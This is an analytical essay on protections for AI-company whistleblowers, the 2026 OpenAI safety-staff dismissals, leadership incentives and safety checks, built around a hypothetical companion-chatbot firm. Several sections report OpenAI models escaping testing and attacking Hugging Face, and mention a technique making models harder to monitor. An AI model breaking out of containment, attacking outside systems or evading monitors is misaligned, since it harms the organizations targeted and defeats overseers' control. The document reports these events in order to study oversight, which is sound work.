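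Section 1102.5 also protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 itself, and this route may prove more useful. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, so breaking a promise in the framework is a violation that employees can report. What they can report therefore depends on how the framework is worded. If a company promises to run a test before every release, its staff can report a skipped test, but if it promises only to "consider" one, they probably can't.

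SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. Under the statute's text on FindLaw, the company must update the employee every month and show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, except those a report accuses. An employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI warns that someone with an honest but weakly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and then have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

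An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that her protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order before the trial and must consider how the retaliation might frighten other employees. The threat of a lawsuit matters far more than the fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much in about eleven minutes. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports starting in 2027. These summaries may show whether anyone uses the law.

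### European and securities law

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects more people, including employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, according to Koivula and Koch. Since August 2, 2026, it has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act. To be protected, a report still has to concern a breach of EU law, but EU law forbids more than American law does, and the directive also covers consumer protection, product safety and privacy. A researcher in Berlin could report a suspected breach of the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people.

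The EU's AI Office has an encrypted tool for such reports. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the employee within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and reports back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. That is too slow to stop a launch three weeks away. The directive also protects people who go public in an emergency or after the authorities fail to act in time.

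In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report fraud on investors, but officials at first read it narrowly. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, report that the Department of Labor dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* that it also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

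The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from using a confidentiality agreement or any other means to stop a person from reporting a possible violation to the agency. No comparable federal rule covers warnings about AI safety.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap, but in August 2026 it was still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It went to the Senate's health and labor committee. Twenty-two groups supported it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but in July 2026 the bill tracker PolicySoup listed no further activity.

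In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic colleague, Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. A House discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also contains a section against retaliation. The table compares Grassley's bill with the laws already in force:

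| | SB 53 | EU directive | US securities law | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff responsible for the risk of critical incidents; all employees when they report a violation | Employees, contractors, suppliers, applicants, former workers | Employees of public companies and of their contractors | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Fraud on investors; breaches of SEC rules | AI-related breaches of federal law; substantial and specific dangers |
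| To whom | A manager, the attorney general, a federal authority | The company, an authority, sometimes the public | A supervisor, a federal agency, Congress | A supervisor, an agency, the US attorney general, Congress |
| What they can win | Court orders, damages, legal costs | Compensation and interim relief, which vary by country | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs; double back pay after a report to the SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

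The bill protects employees who report a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond". This wording might encourage companies to fix problems and spare those that already have from outside reports. But Gitau and colleagues object that the employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. For example, the companion's chief executive read two opinions from outside reviewers before she launched it, and her lawyers would certainly argue that doing so was a response.

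Gitau and colleagues support the bill but also want it to protect an employee's visa and unvested shares, and to presume retaliation if the company punishes her within 90 days of a report. These changes would address two of the reasons AI workers keep quiet. A long presumption period could also protect someone who files a weak report because she expects to be dismissed for poor work, although the company could still rebut the presumption.

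### Three people at the companion company

The safety researcher, a contractor and product counsel all know about the 19 heavy users. If they work in California, their protection for telling the attorney general depends on what they report:

| | "Heavy users may be losing their friends" | "The advertisement misleads buyers" |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Probably none | Protection under section 1102.5 |
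| Contractor | None | Probably none |
| Product counsel | None, and she may not disclose it | Very doubtful, because of her duty of confidentiality |

The researcher has the strongest position, but the law protects her only for reporting the less important part of what she knows. SB 53 wouldn't protect her for reporting heavy use, even if the company were large enough and her job were a covered one. If the company kept "healthy" in the advertisement, she could report that as deception and include the usage figures as evidence, so the attorney general would still learn about the heavy users. She should take legal advice before she sends any documents.

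The contractor answered the support line on the evening the update wiped the companion's memory, and spoke to both distressed users. The company can end his contract the day after he reports the incident. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the removal of contractors from the bill's protections among its changes, and section 1102.5 doesn't cover them either. LawAI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat him as an employee, but he would learn whether the court agreed only after losing the work.

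Grassley's bill would cover him, but not a researcher at an outside evaluation group who tests the companion under a partnership, because the researcher has no contract with the company that built it. Companies can fix this without waiting for Congress by promising in every contract, including those with evaluators, not to end the work over a safety report made in good faith.

### What the lawyer may disclose

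Product counsel is an employee, but professional rules restrict what she can report. Her duty of confidentiality under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6 is much wider than attorney–client privilege and covers everything she learns while representing the company. So the researcher may be free to send the usage figures to the attorney general when counsel isn't, even though a court could order the company to hand them over.

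The rule's exception for preventing reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm would probably apply if she learned that the companion was encouraging a particular user to kill himself and the company refused to intervene. It wouldn't apply to the 19 heavy users, since nobody knows whether the companion has harmed them. In California she would also need to believe that a criminal act was about to cause the death or injury, and she would normally have to try to dissuade her client first.

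She can still report the problem to the board, ask her own lawyer what the rules allow, withdraw her sign-off if the product has changed since she gave it, or resign. If the company sells shares, SEC rules may also let her report some violations to the SEC.

Lawyers can sometimes sue a company that punishes them. Sanford Wadler, general counsel of the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, told its audit committee that he suspected bribery in China, and the company dismissed him in 2013. A court let him use confidential information to prove his case, and a jury awarded him about $11 million. An appeals court later threw out part of the verdict but left him around $8 million. But Wadler had reported a suspected crime to people inside the company, so his success is weak evidence that the law would protect a lawyer who warned outsiders about a lawful product.

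### Exit papers and the right to warn

A contract can prevent people from speaking out even when no professional rule does. A confidentiality agreement bars a former employee from revealing particular information, while a non-disparagement agreement bars her from criticizing the company at all, even if she relies only on public information.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision allowing it to do so should not have been in the papers. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the promise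 unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them.

Anthropic had also used such terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising a safety concern. At both companies, the terms became public because former employees and reporters pursued the issue, and a regulator might never have seen them.

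In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help, because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter were anonymous.

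The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who publicly share confidential information after other channels have failed. This last demand is the hardest to accept, because the employee decides whether the channels have failed, and one person with poor judgement can irreversibly reveal a secret. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel where one exists.

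### Whistleblowing policies, published and withheld

OpenAI's public policy on raising concerns confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. But OpenAI prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. An employee who warns about a danger that breaks no law can therefore violate a confidentiality agreement if the warning contains a trade secret.

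In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven AI companies it assessed to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Others described theirs in answers to the institute's questions, which gives outsiders some information but doesn't let an employee check the exact wording. SB 53 has since required frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through a notice at work or in writing every year, but it doesn't require them to publish their policies.

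Contractors and job applicants can only judge a policy they can read, and employees can look up a public policy without revealing their interest in it. These are reasons to publish the policy, even though a company might worry that doing so will invite frivolous complaints or give hostile lawyers a text to pick apart.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

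Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to the people monitoring them. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and each gave an account on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody specified what he had said or when, or put anything in writing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

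Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak and colleagues say in their letter that board members and senior executives knew about Balesni's work with other companies, and that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI told Wang that it had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had given her access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

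The three also denied giving The Information the material for a September 1 article about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They had heard rumors about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI responded the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work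 with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, who received it, or which rule the three broke. It may have good reasons for withholding these details, which could reveal the secrets it wants to protect, harm the reputations of former employees or complicate a lawsuit. Without them, though, people outside the company cannot tell whether this was a serious leak or a minor mistake, such as a careless email.

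The three haven't shown that OpenAI dismissed them for caring about safety. Their letter doesn't name a particular warning that angered OpenAI's leaders, and they haven't published the messages Korbak sent to METR. They also haven't shown that colleagues did the same things and kept their jobs, which would be strong evidence that the stated reason was a pretext.

The two sides disagree most directly about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the three write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was still developing its internal policies during the work. Both could be right, because a rule against sharing sensitive information can be clear in general but useless to an employee whose job is to explain a secret system to an outside investigator. The text of the policies in force that summer would settle much of this disagreement.

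SB 53 might not protect any of the employees OpenAI dismissed. The statute doesn't protect talking to METR's researchers, because METR is neither a government authority nor a manager at OpenAI. If the employees warned their own managers about a catastrophic risk, that warning could be protected. They would first have to show that it contributed to their dismissals, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

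Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. Such disputes rarely end in proof, so her former colleagues have to decide whether to object to the next launch without knowing who is right.

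### How an unclear rule silences people

Whether the three or OpenAI was right, a cautious employee will say less to METR. If the three were right, OpenAI's staff learned that they can lose their jobs for working closely with outside evaluators. If OpenAI was right, honest employees still don't know what the three did, so they can't tell how to avoid doing it.

Suppose an employee knows 100 facts that would help an outside evaluator, and the company has good reason to keep ten of them secret. If the company's confidentiality rule specifies which ten, she can give the evaluator the other 90. If the rule is too vague for her to tell which ten, and she could lose her job for sharing any of them, she may share none, and the evaluator won't get the 90 harmless facts either.

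OpenAI says it agrees with the three employees' recommendations, including one to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. The three had feared that the company would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. These assessors will still need employees to feel free to answer their questions.

A company can make its rules clearer without revealing anything about a particular dismissal. It could publish the general rule that someone broke, such as "Employees may not forward design documents to private accounts". It could also ask a board committee or an outside lawyer to examine the evidence and announce whether the employee broke a written rule and whether others did the same thing without being punished.

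An independent review is best done before the dismissal. A company that suspects a leak may have to cut off an employee's access within the hour, but it can suspend her on full pay while someone independent checks the facts. This costs a few weeks of salary, and it would have given Wang a chance to show the requests she had made to the IT department.

### Keeping secrets while letting people report

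AI companies legitimately need to keep some information secret. A thief who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without the company's safeguards. Attackers can use details of an unrepaired security flaw, and a competitor may copy a training method that cost millions. OpenAI also says its technology has implications for US national security. The companion company has recordings of people talking about their illnesses and marriages, and a researcher who posted them as evidence would violate the privacy of the users she wanted to protect.

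Employees can report a problem to someone able to act on it without making most of these secrets public. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Like the other laws, it doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal. A company can fill this gap by promising not to sue or punish anyone who reports a serious danger in confidence to a regulator.

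The companion company could give all staff and contractors a one-page guide to what they may share:

| Information | With an evaluator the company has approved | With a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Usage figures and test results without names | Yes, without asking | Yes |
| Testers' opinions and disagreements | Yes, without asking | Yes |
| Recordings of calls | Only on the company's systems, with the user's consent | Only what the report needs, after legal advice |
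| Code and design documents | On the company's systems | Only what the report needs, in confidence |
| Legal advice | Only if the general counsel agrees | Not without advice from the employee's own lawyer |

The guide can't anticipate everything, so one named person should answer questions about it in writing within a working day. An employee who follows the answer should be protected even if it later proves wrong. The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers, because an evaluator may need a fact that evening during an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack. It makes sense to let the employee share test results and figures if she hears nothing by the deadline, but to have her withhold code and recordings until someone replies.

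## How leaders' decisions strengthen or weaken every check

A guide can tell the companion's staff what they may share with an evaluator, but they will rely on it only if they believe their leaders mean it. They have already seen the chief executive launch on the original date even though two reviewers from outside the product team recommended a longer trial, and whoever tests the next product will remember that.

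Tone at the top is what leaders show, by their words and decisions, to be rewarded, tolerated or punished. Auditors have used the phrase since the 1980s. In 1987 the Treadway Commission, an American inquiry into accounting fraud, concluded that the tone top managers set was the most important influence on honest financial reporting. The word "tone" suggests speeches, but employees learn more from decisions they can check:

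| Decision | Encourages objections | Discourages objections |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | The launch date moves when a required test runs late | The test gets shorter as the date approaches |
| Bonuses | A hold costs the product team nothing | Managers lose money for every week of delay |
| Promotions | The company promotes someone who stopped a launch | The company promotes only people who launch on time |
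| Budgets | Leaders pay for testing before they choose a date | The safety team has to borrow testers from the product team |
| Answers to objections | The reasons concern the hazard | The reasons concern the schedule |
| Releases | The company has delayed a product at real cost | No hold has ever moved a launch date |

A pattern of decisions is better evidence of how leaders treat safety checks than a single decision, since a company may launch on time because the product was ready. If staff placed 12 holds in three years and every launch still went ahead on its original date, a tester can reasonably conclude that the dates are fixed and the holds are a formality.

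A chief executive can discourage objections without meaning to. She may sincerely ask staff to speak up and, in the same week, approve a bonus plan that the finance department copied from last year and that pays out for every product launched by June.

### Do employees report more to leaders they trust?

Surveys suggest that leaders influence whether employees report misconduct, though the effect is modest. In ECI's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015), employees who saw misconduct reported it 71% of the time if they believed top management was committed to ethics, and 56% of the time if ethics seemed a lower priority. They also reported misconduct less often when the main offenders were middle or top managers (59%) than when the offenders were not managers (67%).

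Suppose leaders' conduct caused the whole gap between 56% and 71%, and the same rates applied to reporting hazards. With the companion's five engineers, who each have a 40% chance of noticing a hazard, the company would hear about 72% of hazards under the less committed leaders and 81% under the more committed ones. The gain is useful, but almost a fifth of hazards would still go unreported under the more committed leaders.

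*Encouraging employees to report unethical conduct internally* (Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues, 2013) presents three studies of direct supervisors. The largest used a survey of 33,756 employees at 16 manufacturing and technology companies. About 19% had personally seen a breach of their company's ethical standards in the past year, and roughly half of those had reported it. Employees also rated their supervisors on a five-point scale for behaviour such as setting a good example and keeping promises.

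For an employee with average coworkers, each extra point in the supervisor's score was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of reporting, which would raise a 50% chance of reporting to about 57%. All the measured factors together, including coworkers' behavior and fear of retaliation, accounted for only about 8% of the variation in who reported.

The supervisor's influence also depended on the rest of the team. Reporting rose clearly with the supervisor's rating among employees who thought well of their coworkers' ethics, but hardly at all among those who thought badly of them. The researchers had found the same pattern among 197 new salespeople at a food company, but had asked them only what they would do if they saw a breach.

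To test cause and effect, Mayer and colleagues ran an experiment with 116 people. Each believed they were working online in a team of six that could win $300, but the researchers were playing the other five. Some participants got a message from their leader about following the rules and doing things the right way, while others got one telling them to do whatever it took to win. Then a teammate announced that he had looked up answers on his phone, which the rules forbade, and the others either objected or congratulated him.

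Afterwards, 47% of the participants mentioned the cheating to the experimenter. The leader's message made no clear difference on average, but it increased reporting when the teammates had objected too. Participants in that situation were less afraid of retaliation, which partly explained why they reported more. So if the companion's chief executive tells everyone to raise concerns, but the product team groans whenever a tester does, her message may have very little effect.

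The surveys can't show how much of this leaders cause. The same people rated their supervisor and said whether they had reported, and someone whose report went well may rate the supervisor more highly afterwards. The experiment avoids this problem, but its participants averaged about 20 years old, had no careers at stake in the team, and heard from their leader only once. All three studies concern broken rules. A tester who suspects that a lawful product makes people lonely has a harder decision, because she may not be sure that anything is wrong.

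Having a supportive boss may not be enough to make employees report wrongdoing. Mayer and colleagues cite a 2005 review in which employees with supportive supervisors were more likely to say they would report wrongdoing (a correlation of 0.28) but slightly less likely to have reported it (−0.12). The reviewers suggested that people may want to protect a boss they like.

A 2007 study by James Detert and Ethan Burris covered 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees offered more ideas for improvement to managers they considered open, and managers' behavior had the strongest effect on whether the best performers spoke up. A company with dismissive managers may therefore miss the opinions of its best employees, which it needs most.

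### Why one rushed launch weakens every check

If the same deadline weakens both a company's legal review and its staff review, each is less likely to catch what the other misses.

Suppose half of a company's launches are rushed. In a calm launch, the lawyers miss 10% of hazards and the staff miss 20%. In a rushed launch, the lawyers miss 50% and the staff miss 60%. On average, then, the lawyers miss 30% and the staff miss 40%, and a manager who multiplies these averages will expect 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of hazards to slip past both. The true figure is

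½ × (0.1 × 0.2) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.6) = 1% + 15% = 16%.

The manager's estimate is too low because the lawyers and the staff do badly on the same launches. Fifteen of every 16 hazards that get through do so in a rushed launch. (This assumes that hazards are equally common in both kinds of launch, and that within each kind the two groups miss things independently.)

The company could hire a third team of reviewers. If the deadline affects them as it affects the staff, they will miss 20% of hazards in calm launches and 60% in rushed ones. The share of hazards that everyone misses would then fall from 16% to about 9%. But the chief executive could get the same result without hiring anyone, by rushing a quarter of launches instead of half.

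A third team would help much more if it kept its own schedule. If it missed 20% of hazards in every launch, rushed or not, only about 3% of hazards would get past all three teams. This is a reason to have some reviewers whose time and pay don't depend on the person who sets the launch date.

The checks share other pressures besides time. If the chief executive makes it known that she needs this product to impress investors, counsel will be more inclined to read doubtful facts in the company's favor, the tester will wonder whether her concern is worth raising, and the head of safety will hesitate to order a long hold. This can happen without anyone coordinating it or giving an improper order.

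### Schedule pressure on the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, was about to order hundreds of fuel-saving jets from Airbus. Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new plane and chose the quicker option of putting new engines on its old 737. Former employees told the New York Times in 2019 that managers had pushed engineers to submit drawings at roughly double the usual pace.

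The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. A Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor would leave the plane vulnerable, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee, published in 2020.

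Leaders had also made some safety changes expensive before anyone proposed them. Boeing had agreed in a sales contract to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the 737 MAX required simulator training for pilots. An engineer who wanted a change that might require such training was therefore asking the company to risk having to give that discount.

The pressure also affected employees who were supposed to resist it, including those who checked Boeing's planes on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The committee found that 39% of these reported undue pressure in a 2016 internal survey, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

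In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, emailed the head of the program and recommended stopping the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson later testified that he told the program head the military would have stopped in such conditions, and the program head replied that the military isn't a profit-making organization. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, the plane's software had pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

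The schedule doesn't fully explain what went wrong. Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, and they might have made the same assumption with another year to work. Many aircraft built to tight schedules have flown safely for decades, and Pierson's warning was about the factory rather than the software. But an engineer, a test pilot, the regulator's delegates and a factory manager all had reasons for concern, and all worked for a company trying to catch up with Airbus. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion.

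### The warnings before OpenAI's models broke out

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and other organizations, two employees wrote to top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard carries its account in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

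OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report, according to a summary of The Straits Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

The executives did reply to the employees, whom the Times describes as ignored, but they responded to a question about monitoring by discussing the schedule. If an executive had written, "We monitor these three kinds of test, we don't monitor the fourth, and we accept the risk because the models can't reach the internet," the employees could have checked whether that was true.

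It's hard to know whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. The two employees are anonymous, and the public doesn't know what measures they proposed, if any, or how many other warnings the executives received that month. Still, OpenAI's later changes support the two employees. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) lists what the company has strengthened since, including the isolation of its research systems, the monitoring of models during training and evaluations, and the rules on when to escalate a concern. Chris Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, so this is the company's own description.

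The hurry didn't save much time, because OpenAI paused training after the attack (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* warned customers to expect longer waits for new AI agents.

Other OpenAI staff were raising security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, five people told Reuters. Several former employees were not surprised when the company disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). An employee who has seen leaders brush off one kind of security warning may not bother to send them another, even if the first was about protecting a building from spies and the second is about containing a model.

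### What staff at two companies feared in November 2026

By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen sources who spoke to Mills for Axios. Several expected executives to choose profits over safety. Employees at more than one leading company also felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

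Although two dozen people is a lot for a news story, the companies have thousands of employees, so the article can't show how common these fears are. The fears matter even if the executives mean well, because a researcher who expects profit to come first has little reason to spend an evening writing up a doubtful test result.

The sources also described a debate about whether companies should stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The Hugging Face attack supports this point, since unreleased models carried it out. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic may hold back even when that is expensive, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

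OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI had described its safeguards six days earlier in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They include the tests and monitoring for internal use, isolated environments for models still in research, and protection against misuse after release. Lehane adds that OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of its Astra model before more staff could use it. These rules directly address the problem the two employees had raised, because they apply long before a launch.

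Both replies describe something a skeptical employee can check. Anthropic's staff know whether the training run started late, and OpenAI's staff will find out whether a model that fails the new evaluation stays locked. David Robinson objected to the rush between launches when he resigned from OpenAI that autumn, so employees there have a particular reason to watch whether the new rules leave more time for testing.

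### The leaders' side

Leaders have a serious argument against waiting. If a careful company delays, its customers may go to a less careful one, and more people may get hurt.

Suppose the companion would harm 1% of its customers if it launched now, and a longer trial would cut that to 0.4%. A rival's companion harms 3%. If a share s of the customers would switch to the rival during the delay and stay there, the delay reduces the total harm only if

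0.4 × (1 − s) + 3 × s < 1,

which means that s must be below about 23%. If the rival's product is only slightly worse and harms 1.5% of its customers, the delay reduces the harm unless more than about 55% switch.

"Someone worse will get there first" can be a good reason to launch only if many customers would leave and the rival is much more dangerous. A chief executive who relies on this argument should tell the staff how many customers she expects to lose and how much more dangerous she thinks the rival is. A four-week delay rarely loses a company a quarter of a market for good, though a six-month delay might.

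AI companies face this problem on a larger scale. In September, Sam Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement may be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Three days later, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that he thought the shift toward safety would have a downside but be worth it.

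On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the two argue that a company can lose ground if it holds back alone, and that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. But they also value competition, because it gives customers a choice and helps prevent any one company from becoming too powerful.

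Shared limits would help a leader who wants to wait but fears being the only one to do so. These limits don't exist yet. OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or what a company would have to show to pass it. Until the companies agree on this, each chief executive has to decide how far behind competitors they are willing to fall.

Leaders also have to settle disagreements. At the companion company, the tester might want four more weeks, the support staff might want an urgent fix released tonight, and the finance director might point out that the money runs out in March. Each can be right about their own part, but if the chief executive waited for everyone to agree, the most stubborn person would end up making the decision.

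An override is therefore not a sign of bad leadership if the chief executive has answered the objection.

### Acts that are costly enough to believe

Any leader can say "safety comes first", including one who doesn't mean it. Employees learn more from an act that a careless leader would refuse to perform because it costs too much. The companion's chief executive has several available:

- She can delay the next product because of a junior employee's concern and tell the whole company why. At the companion's rates, four weeks would cost $2 million.
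- She can hold back executives' launch bonuses, including her own, for two years, and cancel them if an inquiry finds that they dismissed a hazard without checking it. An executive who expected trouble would fight this.
- She can promote someone who placed a hold that turned out to be unnecessary. The managers who lost the time will resent it, and every tester will notice.
- She can refuse to announce a launch date until the safety team has finished planning its tests, even if that means missing the Christmas season.
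- She can give up some of her own power, for example by requiring the board's consent before she overrides a long hold.

The last of these is the most convincing because it still limits her when she is under pressure and wants to change her mind. It also has the greatest drawback. A board that meets four times a year may be too slow to release an urgent fix, so she could keep the power to override a hold on security repairs.

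By this standard, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of its leaders' priorities than anything Altman has said about pacing. Its support for new laws is weaker evidence than that decision but stronger than Altman's statements. In September it endorsed a California bill, SB 1119, that would require age checks, risk assessments and independent audits for companion chatbots used by children. Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI once declined to endorse some of the bills it now supports. An audit costs money and may turn up embarrassing facts, but a law also binds competitors, so OpenAI gives up less than it would by adopting the same rules alone.

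Cost isn't a perfect guide to a leader's commitment to safety. A leader could delay a harmless product for show, or make one expensive gesture and then rush the next five launches. Employees should give more weight to delays that addressed a particular hazard, and to leaders who have made such delays more than once.

The chief executive launched the companion without the longer trial, but she can still run that trial. She could offer a shorter memory to customers who agree to take part, pay for the study out of the launch budget, and promise to change the product for everyone if heavy use falls. She would also have to tell the tester, in front of the people who saw the tester lose the argument, that the company should have run the trial before the launch.

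## Testing whether the checks work

Suppose the companion company has since written rules for holds, overrides and answers to concerns. A director who joins the board a year after the launch can read them, but she won't learn from them whether a tester would dare to place a hold, or what happened to the last person who objected. An auditor or regulator reading the same rules wouldn't learn this either.

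### The records to request

The director can start by asking for six kinds of record from the past three years:

| Record | What to check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Holds placed | The hazard, the date, and the job of the person who placed the hold | Staff may have fixed a problem before anyone needed a hold |
| Holds lifted | Who lifted each one, and whether the team had met the condition | Someone may have reworded the condition until the product met it |
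| Overrides | Whether the reasons address the hazard | A manager may have talked the tester into withdrawing the hold, so no override appears |
| Time to answer | The longest waits, and whether each answer came before the launch | "Thanks, noted" may count as an answer |
| Concerns still open | How old they are, and how many people raised the same one | Staff can close a file without fixing anything |
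| Departures of people who objected | How many left or changed teams, compared with similar colleagues | People leave for many reasons |

She should ask for the original entries, because a summary that reads "three holds, all resolved" would not show that the product manager lifted all three the evening before a launch.

An ordinary reporting system may be too slow to resolve a concern before a product launches. Among customers of NAVEX, a large seller of such systems, the median company took 28 days to close a case in 2025, up from 21 the year before (*Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*). At that speed, a tester who reported a hazard three weeks before a launch would get an answer a week after it.

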